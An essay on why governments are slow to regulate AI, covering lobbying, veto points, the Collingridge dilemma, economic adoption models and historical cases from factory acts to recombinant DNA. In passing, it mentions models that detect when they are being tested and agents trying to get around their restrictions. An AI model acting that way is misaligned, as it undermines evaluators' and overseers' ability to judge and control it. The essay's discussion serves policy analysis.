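It is hard to regulate a product without knowing what it can do. The United Nations panel reports that government experts mostly see the test data that AI developers choose to share, although the law now requires some disclosures. The developers also design most of the safety tests, and no independent body checks their models the way regulators check medicines and aircraft. Governments have little experience of their own to draw on, since private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

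Legislators want evidence before they vote for a law, but without a law they can't make companies hand it over. Legislators can still act on incomplete evidence, as the EU and California did when they imposed duties to document models or report incidents without first seeing everything that developers knew.

A lack of information also doesn't explain why some legislatures have passed nothing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI companies themselves were giving "dire warnings" about the national security risks of frontier models. Members of Congress heard these warnings and expressed concern, but no bill had enough support to pass. Better information would have helped them write a good rule, but they already knew there was a problem to discuss.

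### Too few technical staff

The UN panel also says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change and adapt their rules to it. GAO asked five American departments and agencies how they buy AI, and officials at all five said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to work out how to compare bids. Officials who can't tell a good AI product from a bad one will also find it hard to judge a developer's safety report.

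Pay is part of the problem, because leading AI companies offer researchers far more than civil-service scales allow. But higher salaries wouldn't remove all the delay. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to a year. The Small Business Administration paused all use of AI in March 2025 to check it against new executive orders. GAO (2026) found that in April 2026 officials were still revising their policies, and the pause still covered everything except seven early-stage projects. Hiring more data scientists would not necessarily have ended the pause sooner.

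Who an agency hires may matter as well as how many people it hires. *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* encourages agencies to recruit more rule-writers from industry, advocacy groups and state governments. People from industry know how the technology works, but some will hope to return there and could be reluctant to upset a future employer.

A shortage of experts mostly slows a government down after it has passed a law. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the national authorities meant to supervise companies weren't ready. But California passed SB 53 in nine months, even though its legislature has far fewer technical staff than the federal government.

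### Lobbying and election money

A new rule may cost a few companies a great deal while giving each voter only a small benefit, so the companies have more reason to fight it than voters have to defend it. Spending on lobbying has grown as regulation has become more likely. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and that OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, on subjects from data centres to competition law, and a company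 may lobby for a rule as well as against one.

Election spending was larger, and most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's super PACs want to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who promote them. A rival network, Public First, opposes the industry's campaign against regulation.

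The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, Bot Mutiny reports, citing an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator and who lost his race. Other state legislators considering such a bill will have noticed, and if some decide not to write one, that effect won't appear in any election result.

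It is less clear that the money has slowed Congress down. Only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the Intercept analysis, describes them changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though candidates lose for many reasons. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". The industry's super PACs also haven't won their main demand, since Congress has not blocked state AI laws and the leading bills of December 2026 would leave the stronger ones in place.

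### The fear of falling behind

Politicians often give competition with China as a reason not to regulate. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China".

A simple game between two countries illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a safety rule benefits each country that adopts it by s, but sets that country back by d relative to its rival if the rival doesn't adopt it. A country that adopts the rule alone gains s − d. If both adopt it, each gains s. When d is greater than s, neither country will adopt the rule first, even though both would be better off if both did.

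The balance between how much a rule protects people at home and how much it costs the country's AI industry helps to explain which rules have come quickly. A ban on publishing fake nude images protects people and costs the industry almost nothing, so a government has no reason to wait for others. A rule on frontier models may cost the industry a lot. It also protects people less than it would if every country had the rule, because a dangerous model can come from abroad.

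But politicians can easily exaggerate the danger of falling behind China. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which is far more drastic than the public safety frameworks that the FRONTIER Act would require. Leading companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them would hardly help China overtake those companies. China itself had binding rules for generative AI in 2023. Rivalry can also make governments act sooner, as the White House did once it saw the hacking ability of models like Mythos as a matter of national security.

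### What is delay good for?

Some delay protects people from their own government. If an agency has to publish a proposed rule and wait, the people affected can object before the rule binds them. Judges can also stop an agency that exceeds its powers. For this reason, some advocates of limited government welcome agencies' lower success rate in court since *Loper Bright*. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the lower rate as a sign that judges are again deciding what the law means.

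Delay also gives officials time to find mistakes and explain their decisions. The Yackees counted the words in National Park Service rules and found that the average final rule had 849 words up to 1975 and 4,014 afterwards, partly because the agency began answering the public's comments. In a 1959 rule, officials wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented", so readers can't tell whether anyone objected or why. But comments can be useful without taking years. China's regulator published a draft rule requiring chatbots to always tell the truth, then dropped that requirement three months later.

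A slow process also makes it harder for whichever group moves first to write the law for everyone else. People who want a faster Congress tend to overlook that it could also speed up laws they oppose. If a bill needed only one chamber's approval, the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws could have become law within weeks, and those who wanted weaker rules would have won before most voters had heard of the ban.

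An essay from the Niskanen Center argues that this kind of defence, which appeals to legitimacy and accountability, can justify almost any procedure, because nobody can prove that removing one would do no harm. Long procedures may also help the powerful groups they are supposed to restrain, since a large company can pay lawyers to file comments for years and a parents' group usually can't. Legitimacy and accountability are good reasons to have public comment and court review, but they don't show that a workplace safety standard should take nearly eight years.

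### Which delays could a government remove?

Money would help most with the lack of expertise. A legislature could hire engineers, pay them better and give agencies a faster way to buy software without changing how laws are made. Closing the information gap is also fairly cheap, but it requires a law that forces developers to disclose their test results or admit outside evaluators, and that law has to get past the veto points.

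Procedure is easier to change than it looks, because Congress wrote many of the requirements and could set deadlines or exempt a particular AI rule from some of them, as it did for a few OSHA standards. But the right to challenge the government in court is a basic part of constitutional government, and few people would want to give it up to get a rule a year sooner.

Some veto points are effectively permanent, such as the US Constitution's requirement that both chambers pass a bill and the president's power to veto it. Senators could change the 60-vote rule and the boundaries between committees, which are the Senate's own arrangements. Independent election spending is harder to limit because the Supreme Court treats it as protected speech. No single government can end competition between countries, but two governments that agreed on the same rule could avoid much of the harm it causes.

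### Why are some governments faster than others?

Information and expertise don't explain the differences between governments very well. AI companies keep the same secrets from every government, and the US federal government should, if anything, find it easiest to learn what they know, since most of them are based in the United States. Yet California and the EU have binding rules for frontier models, while Congress has passed none.

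The number of people who must agree explains more of the delay. China's internet regulator could issue its generative AI measures quickly because no legislature had to vote on them, whereas China's general AI law, which needs a vote, has made no such progress. In California, a simple majority in each chamber can pass an ordinary bill, and one party held both chambers and the governorship. The EU's 27 national governments adopted the AI Act under weighted-majority rules, so no single country could block it. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills.

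Economic interests and competition probably matter too. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Rules for frontier models therefore burden European companies relatively little. But the burden on local companies can't be decisive, because California is home to several of the leading developers and regulated them anyway.

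Veto points help determine how fast a government can act once its leaders want to, but not whether they want to. California's governor had veto power in both 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, and 2025, when he signed the weaker SB 53.

### Unable or unwilling?

A government may take so long because its leaders don't want a law, although "cannot keep pace" suggests that it is trying. Faster procedures don't help much in that case. In September 2026, the most powerful people in Washington would probably not have passed an AI law even if they could have done so in a day. Roll Call reports that Johnson said AI companies could "self-police", and that President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

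The White House did act about two weeks later, choosing soft law in the form of its accord with the industry. People can reasonably criticise that decision, but the slowness of government didn't make it necessary.

The case of Cruz and Klobuchar is harder to judge. Both wanted a bill, and the need for agreement between the parties stopped them, which looks like real inability. But congressional leaders also decide which bills get time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call that he didn't expect a vote on AI soon, citing a tight timetable and other priorities. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a fairly weak one on household electricity costs.

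## Should governments act before the evidence is clear?

Some politicians hold off on an AI law because they think it is too early to know what the law should prevent, not because they are giving in to lobbyists or to fear of China. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

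Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other things depend on cars that change is difficult. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, it is normal not to know a technology's effects early on, because the technology is still changing and its effects become visible only as people build it into products and use them widely.

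Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions they can easily correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does only minor damage that they can soon repair. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), this means keeping several technical options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. It also means being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power or the space shuttle, because they are expensive to change if the original decision was wrong.

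For AI, following this advice depends heavily on how a company releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model within hours. The United Nations panel says that a company has almost no ability to prevent misuse once it has published the model's weights. But published weights also keep some options open, because a hospital or ministry that runs its own copy can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. A government that follows Collingridge's advice therefore has to weigh a company's ability to fix or withdraw a model against the independence that published weights give users.

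Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, people have to estimate how likely and how serious their mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecasting Collingridge said they couldn't do. In 1908 nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. The objection is a good one if people know nothing about a technology's effects, but Croy points out that they usually know something. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. Officials can already say a fair amount about AI's effects on fraud and hacking, but much less about how it will change politics or childhood.

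### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel's July 2026 report describes an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's problem in which good evidence of a risk may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Collingridge worried mainly that society comes to depend on a technology, whereas the panel worries that evidence lags behind AI development. If researchers spend two years studying how a chatbot affects schoolchildren, its developer will probably have replaced the underlying model several times before they publish, so their evidence would be partly out of date as well as late.

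The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways of getting evidence sooner. Its mandate is scientific and excludes recommending policies, so it does not tell governments to act at once. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did, telling governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

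Neither statement settles whether governments should act early. Scientists can't guarantee the safety of most new technologies, and the risk that evidence will come too late is a reason to act now only if acting early and being wrong would do less harm than acting late.

Governments also sometimes fail to act on evidence they already have. A 2001 report from the European Environment Agency found many past cases in which adequate information about a hazard existed well before regulators took decisive action. The information either did not reach the right decision-makers early enough, or they discounted it. More research would not have helped much in those cases. The report also describes harms that were invisible at first. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people inhale it, so by the time doctors understood the danger, it was too late to prevent many of the deaths.

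### A model of cautious adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, many sectors, such as banking and education, start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do serious harm in the sectors that use it, which the paper calls a "disaster". Those sectors then try to switch back, but some can't. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

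The calculation uses these quantities:

- g_O and g_N are the yearly growth rates of the old and new technologies.
- ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future.
- μ is society's current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming. If λ is 0.05, the average wait is 20 years.
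- η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back.
- α is the new technology's relative advantage, meaning how well it suits the sector.
- q is the logarithm of the new technology's lead in quality, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's.
- δ is the yearly damage in a sector that uses the new technology after a disaster, measured in units of that technology's quality.

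A sector should adopt the new technology if the extra output it gets now is greater than the loss it risks:

α − e^(−q) > μλη × [e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves this sector stuck with the new technology. The bracket is what the sector would then lose over all future years: the output of the old technology, which it can't return to, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into a single present value.

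Solving for δ gives the highest damage at which adoption is still worthwhile, which Acemoglu and Lensman call L:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)]

Suppose that α is 1 and the new technology is twice as good as the old one, so that e^(−q) is 0.5. Let ρ be 5%, g_O 1% and g_N 3%. Let μλη be 1% a year, which could mean a 40% perceived chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years and a 50% chance of getting stuck. The square bracket is then 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, and L is 1 + 0.02 × 37.5 = 1.75. If the damage varies evenly across sectors from 1 to 3, only 37.5% of sectors should adopt the new technology, even though it is twice as good as the old one in all of them.

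| Case | L | Share of sectors that should adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 1.75 | 37.5% |
| New technology grows at 4% instead of 3% | 1.375 | 18.75% |
| Belief in disaster halves | 2.75 | 87.5% |

Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one is coming, but only slowly. If a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, it takes about 20 years without one for that estimate to fall from 40% to 20%. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe.

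Private companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for instance, may profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could correct this if the rate differed by sector, though a government would need very detailed information to set it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until a set date, and let other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

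### Why would faster progress call for more caution?

In the example above, raising the technology's growth rate from 3% to 4% halves the share of sectors that should adopt it, although most people would expect faster improvement to justify faster adoption. One reason is that damage grows faster too, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Each unit of yearly net damage has a present value of 50 units at 3% growth and 100 at 4%. The other reason is that a short delay loses a smaller share of the technology's total benefit when growth is faster, because more of that benefit lies far in the future, where a few years' wait hardly affects it.

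This comparison holds the new technology's current lead fixed. Over time, faster growth also widens the lead, which is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the effect favoring caution outweighs this one only after a certain date. Their illustration starts with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. But adoption should start earlier in the faster case. Putting the same values into the formula gives about nine years before the first sectors should adopt, compared with about 18 in the slower case.

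The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), is more guarded in its summary. It says the best adoption path "typically" accelerates, and it limits the growth result to damages that are "large and proportional" to the new technology's productivity. If the damage were smaller than the benefit, society would keep using the technology even after a disaster, and faster growth could then favour adoption. Proportional damage is a reasonable assumption for disinformation or hacking, where a better tool does more harm, but less so for mistakes such as wrong medical answers, which should become rarer as the technology improves.

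The result doesn't cover the most extreme forecasts for AI either. The discount rate must exceed the new technology's growth rate, or future benefits would add up to infinity. Economic growth of 30% a year, which some people use to define transformative AI, is far above that limit.

I would not read "40 years" or "60 years" as advice to anyone.

Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values in the formula are hugely uncertain, and in the worked example, halving just one of them raises the right level of adoption from 37.5% to 87.5%. The model is less useful for calculating that level than for showing which facts matter, above all whether a sector could switch back.

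### What if people learn about harm only by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. If it does, waiting looks less attractive, because a society that waits learns more slowly.

Gans (2024) builds a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty at full adoption.

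Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, would do damage of 3 per period if harmful, and has a 35% chance of being harmful. Results in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. Without any learning, AI isn't worth adopting, since the expected result is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 per period. Now suppose people can learn through use and can also stop using it. Full adoption still costs 0.05 in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, in which case people gain 1 in the second period, and otherwise they stop. The total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.54, so a government should encourage adoption even though it expects a small loss at first. With these values, that holds for any chance of harm up to about 49%. (The formula printed in Gans's manuscript has a minus sign where his own payoff equation implies a plus, and 49%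 is the corrected figure.)

If people can't stop using AI once they have adopted it, full adoption has an expected loss of about 0.1. But adopting it in just under half of possible uses still has a small expected gain of about 0.09, because the value of what people learn outweighs the risk of being unable to stop. The table shows how the chance to learn should change early adoption.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
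| --- | --- | --- |
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, faster if it looks somewhat harmful |
| By laboratory study, without use | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, no change if it looks harmful |

If nothing more could be learned about AI, optimists would adopt it everywhere at once and pessimists would not adopt it at all. The chance to learn gives optimists a reason to hold back and pessimists a reason to try AI in a few places.

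Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves much the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs often do, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to it. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students will stop trying once every classmate has one. A government that waits for laboratory evidence of effects like this may never get it.

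Learning through use is a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Gans's argument relies on people being able to stop the damage by stopping use, but a government that withdraws a model after an attack can't bring back the dead. His model also has harm appear within one period, whereas the harm from asbestos took decades to appear. For dangerous abilities, developers and governments have to rely mainly on tests before release, even though some models can detect when they are being tested.

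Gans also recommends two ways to limit the damage from a wrong guess. A government can prepare for harm, for instance by spending on cybersecurity or on support for people who lose their jobs. It can also fund research into different designs for AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. The early development of nuclear power favoured designs that suited military needs, and safer or more efficient ones lost out. Funding research into alternatives is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

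### The value of waiting to legislate

The same reasoning can also support passing no law for now. Rinehart borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that owns land can build a factory today or wait to see whether demand grows, and the freedom to wait has value. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option. They can write a rule now or wait until they know more, and writing one too early gives up that freedom. In the meantime, he says, AI is already subject to some governance, with more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents at the federal level in the United States.

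Waiting is especially valuable if a bad law is hard to remove. Dickinson gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers who broke into sensitive computers. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Soon most office workers used such a computer, usually under an employer's policy on personal use. On one reading of the act, an employee who broke that policy by checking private email at work was also breaking federal law. Courts disagreed about this until 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to see. The case involved a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

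The case shows how long a legal mistake can last, but it doesn't fully support Dickinson's preference for general law. The trouble came from broad wording, which Congress made worse by widening the act's scope ten years later. A narrow law against breaking into computers would probably have worked better over time.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) explain in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* why statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganise their business around a new law, and people whose jobs depend on compliance have a reason to defend it. A mistake can also spread beyond the place that made it. California's fire-safety rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, so manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. Dickinson adds that regulators tend to be too cautious once they have power. The US Food and Drug Administration gets blamed if it approves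 a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who died waiting for a good one.

Dickinson and Frazier conclude that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their examples show that rash laws can do lasting damage, but Dickinson and Frazier don't count the cases on each side, so they can't show which mistake is more common. The European Environment Agency's cases support acting early, but they are just as selective.

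How hard a law is to change also depends on the country. China revised its approach to generative AI within nine months, and the EU amended its AI Act in eight. In the United States, the many veto points that make it hard to pass a law also make it hard to repeal one, so Americans have better reason than most to fear an early mistake.

But those veto points also make the option to wait less valuable, because they slow the response once the danger is clear. If Congress needs three years to pass a law, it has to start three years before the last date on which a law would help, even if the danger isn't clear yet. Rinehart's regulators also need some authority they can use later, and Congress hasn't given any agency the power to block a dangerous frontier model.

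### Which is harder to undo, the technology or the law?

Acemoglu and Lensman want to delay the technology, while Rinehart and Dickinson want to delay the law, but they use one argument. When a decision is hard to reverse and more information is on its way, waiting has value. Suppose that acting now rather than next year brings a benefit of B. Suppose also that there is a probability p that the coming year will show the decision to have been a mistake, and that being stuck with the mistake costs K. Waiting is better if

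p × K > B

Suppose acting now instead of waiting would bring 2 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of being a mistake. If the mistake would do 100 units of harm, waiting is better, because the expected harm is 10. If it would do only 5, acting now is better, because the expected harm is 0.5. People who fear AI think a mistake with the technology would do very large harm, while a mistaken law would do modest harm because a legislature can always repeal it. People who fear regulation think companies will drop a product that doesn't work, whereas a bad statute may last for decades.

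Governments can reasonably wait on some AI risks and act early on others. An employer that discovers bias in its hiring software can stop using it next month, while a detailed statute about such software might outlive the product by 30 years. Waiting is reasonable in that case, particularly if discrimination law already applies. Acting early makes more sense when a model could help someone build a weapon, because nobody can recall copies of its weights after they are published, but even a badly written restriction on publishing them can be repealed, however slowly.

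Delaying a law differs from delaying the technology, though, because companies can keep releasing new models while a government gathers information. An estimate that leaves out any irreversible harm during that time understates the harm of waiting to legislate. Delaying the technology also causes irreversible harm. If a rule holds up an AI system that would have found a cancer earlier, later approval doesn't help the patients who have already died.

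Governments can also sometimes choose something between a strict law and no law. A legislature that is unsure can begin with duties that are easy to drop if they prove unnecessary.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2025, much of the argument about AI law was over how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. Hardly anyone opposes basing policy on evidence. Dickinson and Frazier say the best policy comes from experience, and that lawsuits are a good source of it because they reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. Learning from lawsuits works for harms that are common enough to produce them and small enough that victims survive to sue.

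A high standard of proof also favours whoever holds the evidence, which for AI is mostly the developers. If lawmakers demand strong proof before they require disclosure, a company can put off regulation by saying little. A lack of evidence for a danger is reassuring when independent researchers have looked hard for it, but not when only the developer could have looked.

It makes sense for governments to demand stronger evidence for rules that cost more or are harder to reverse. A ban on a popular product needs a much stronger case than a duty to report serious accidents, which costs relatively little and helps the government find out whether stricter rules are necessary.

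The UN panel describes several measures that would produce evidence. Outside testers could test models on questions that developers have not seen, because a model may have memorised the answers to public tests. With deeper access to a model's internal workings, they could also look for signs of dishonesty that don't appear in its answers. After release, developers could share anonymised data on how people use their models, though they have no common standard for doing this while protecting privacy. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases.

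Incident reports are easy to misread. If reports double in a year while use triples, reported incidents per use have fallen by a third, but the rising total can make AI look more dangerous. Reports also depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved, which is difficult when criminals use a downloaded model that its developer can't monitor. Incident reports would be most useful if they also covered near misses, such as an agent trying and failing to get around its restrictions, because near misses may be the only evidence governments get before the rarest and worst harms occur.

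Dickinson and Frazier warn that disclosure can fail too, because an agency with no experts to assess the reports it receives will collect paperwork without understanding the risks any better. They would delay reporting duties until the agency is ready. Delay makes sense for complicated audits, but less sense for simple incident reports. An agency can hire someone to study old reports later, but it may never recover the details of an incident that nobody recorded.

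## How well did governments keep pace with earlier technologies?

Long before AI, governments had to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence, and their record is mixed. The United States passed a law on atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima but took half a century to limit lead in petrol. Who understood the technology, and whether officials already had some power over the people who used it, mattered more than the technology's speed, which explains little of the difference.

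### Factory laws that nobody enforced

In 1784 magistrates in Lancashire asked a physician, Dr Percival, and several colleagues to investigate conditions in cotton mills. *The Industrial Revolution*, an old economic history, quotes their report, which recommended a shorter working day, above all for children under 14, and time for schooling. The magistrates apparently responded by refusing to let parishes apprentice poor children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day.

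Parliament took another 18 years to act. Its 1802 act banned night work for apprentices and limited their day to 12 hours, but it relied on local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, to check that mill owners complied. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* notes that these visitors often knew the owners socially. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that by 1819 a House of Lords committee had found that magistrates were appointing fewer visitors, visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Parliament passed further acts in 1819 and 1831 without solving the problem.

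The 1833 Factory Act created paid inspectors with the power to impose penalties. There were four of them for 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, and owners widely evaded the law at first. Even visiting one mill every working day, an inspector would have needed more than three years to cover his thousand. The first law with any means of enforcement therefore came 49 years after the doctors' warning, and it took longer to get one that worked well.

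No single disaster forced Parliament to act, and the harm was easy to overlook because children had always worked. People at the time worried about idleness and hardly imagined that overwork could be an evil. But Innes argues that even the weak 1802 act had some value, because later campaigners could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to settle the details.

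### Exploding steamboats

A boiler explosion on the American steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, and one on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830. Congress debated bills after both explosions but passed none. Several states required inspections, starting with Alabama in 1826, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws applied only to travel within each state and achieved very little.

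The federal government did pay for research into why boilers exploded, which engineers didn't understand. A popular theory held that the water inside broke down into gases that then blew up. From 1831 to 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such theories, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved that one. The draft paper *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Few people on the rivers knew of it until the Patent Office circulated long extracts in 1849.

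In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a steamboat safety law that year. It required inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should check. Owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, his only pay for the job, so an inspector who failed boats risked losing customers. (An AI developer that chooses and pays its own safety auditor creates much the same incentive.) A second law, in 1852, made the government pay the inspectors, let them license engineers, and required them to test every boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

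Langlois and his co-authors estimated what each law achieved, using new data on explosions and traffic on the western rivers. They found no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged about 63% less than the earlier trend would have predicted. The timing also fits the 1852 law fairly well, since they found no similar break when they tested 1848 or 1850. A new pump may explain part of the drop. It kept boilers full while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened, and it had come into wide use just before 1852.

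In the same data, explosions per mile travelled had already fallen by more than 85% between the mid-1820s and the early 1850s, as mechanics made many small improvements. But traffic grew so much that deaths rose from 46 in 1825–27 to 644 in 1850–52. People could therefore use accurate figures to argue either for or against regulation.

More recently, governments were also slow to regulate social media, though it is harder to say when the delay began because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, especially to teenagers. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. A few companies ran the largest platforms and held most of the data that outsiders needed to study the effects.

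### Three earlier responses

The quickest law dealt with atomic energy, the most frightening of these technologies. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, two months after the Senate approved it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The act moved control of atomic energy from the army to a five-member civilian commission. According to the Nuclear Museum, scientists from the bomb project had helped defeat an earlier bill that might have left the military in charge.

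Congress could act quickly because the government already owned the laboratories and factories and employed the experts. It didn't have to find out what a private industry was doing or persuade thousands of firms to comply. But the law applied only in the United States, so it could not stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in 1949.

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species, before it had hurt anyone. By 1973 they had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that this work could create new diseases. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The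 National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976.

These guidelines matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. The most dangerous work required airlocks and protective clothing, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no statute. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that NIH paid for the vast majority of the work, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. NIH could also amend the guidelines, and within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal.

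The recombinant DNA case shows that a government can act within three years of a warning, but not that the rules prevented a disaster. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) also doubted that the Asilomar method would work for later controversies. The scientists had raised the issue themselves and settled it before a determined opposition could form. Later disputes, he wrote, often involve economic self-interest and deep moral conflict. There was some commercial interest in the 1970s too, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique before the Asilomar meeting, but no large industry yet depended on it.

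Britain's regulation of embryo research is often considered a success, although Parliament took 12 years to legislate. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984 and recommended a licensing body and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

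That delay was tolerable for two reasons. Britain's Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which inspected clinics and laboratories long before the law required it. The delay also gave Parliament time to change its mind. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* recounts that in February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned all embryo research. The bill failed because its opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time.

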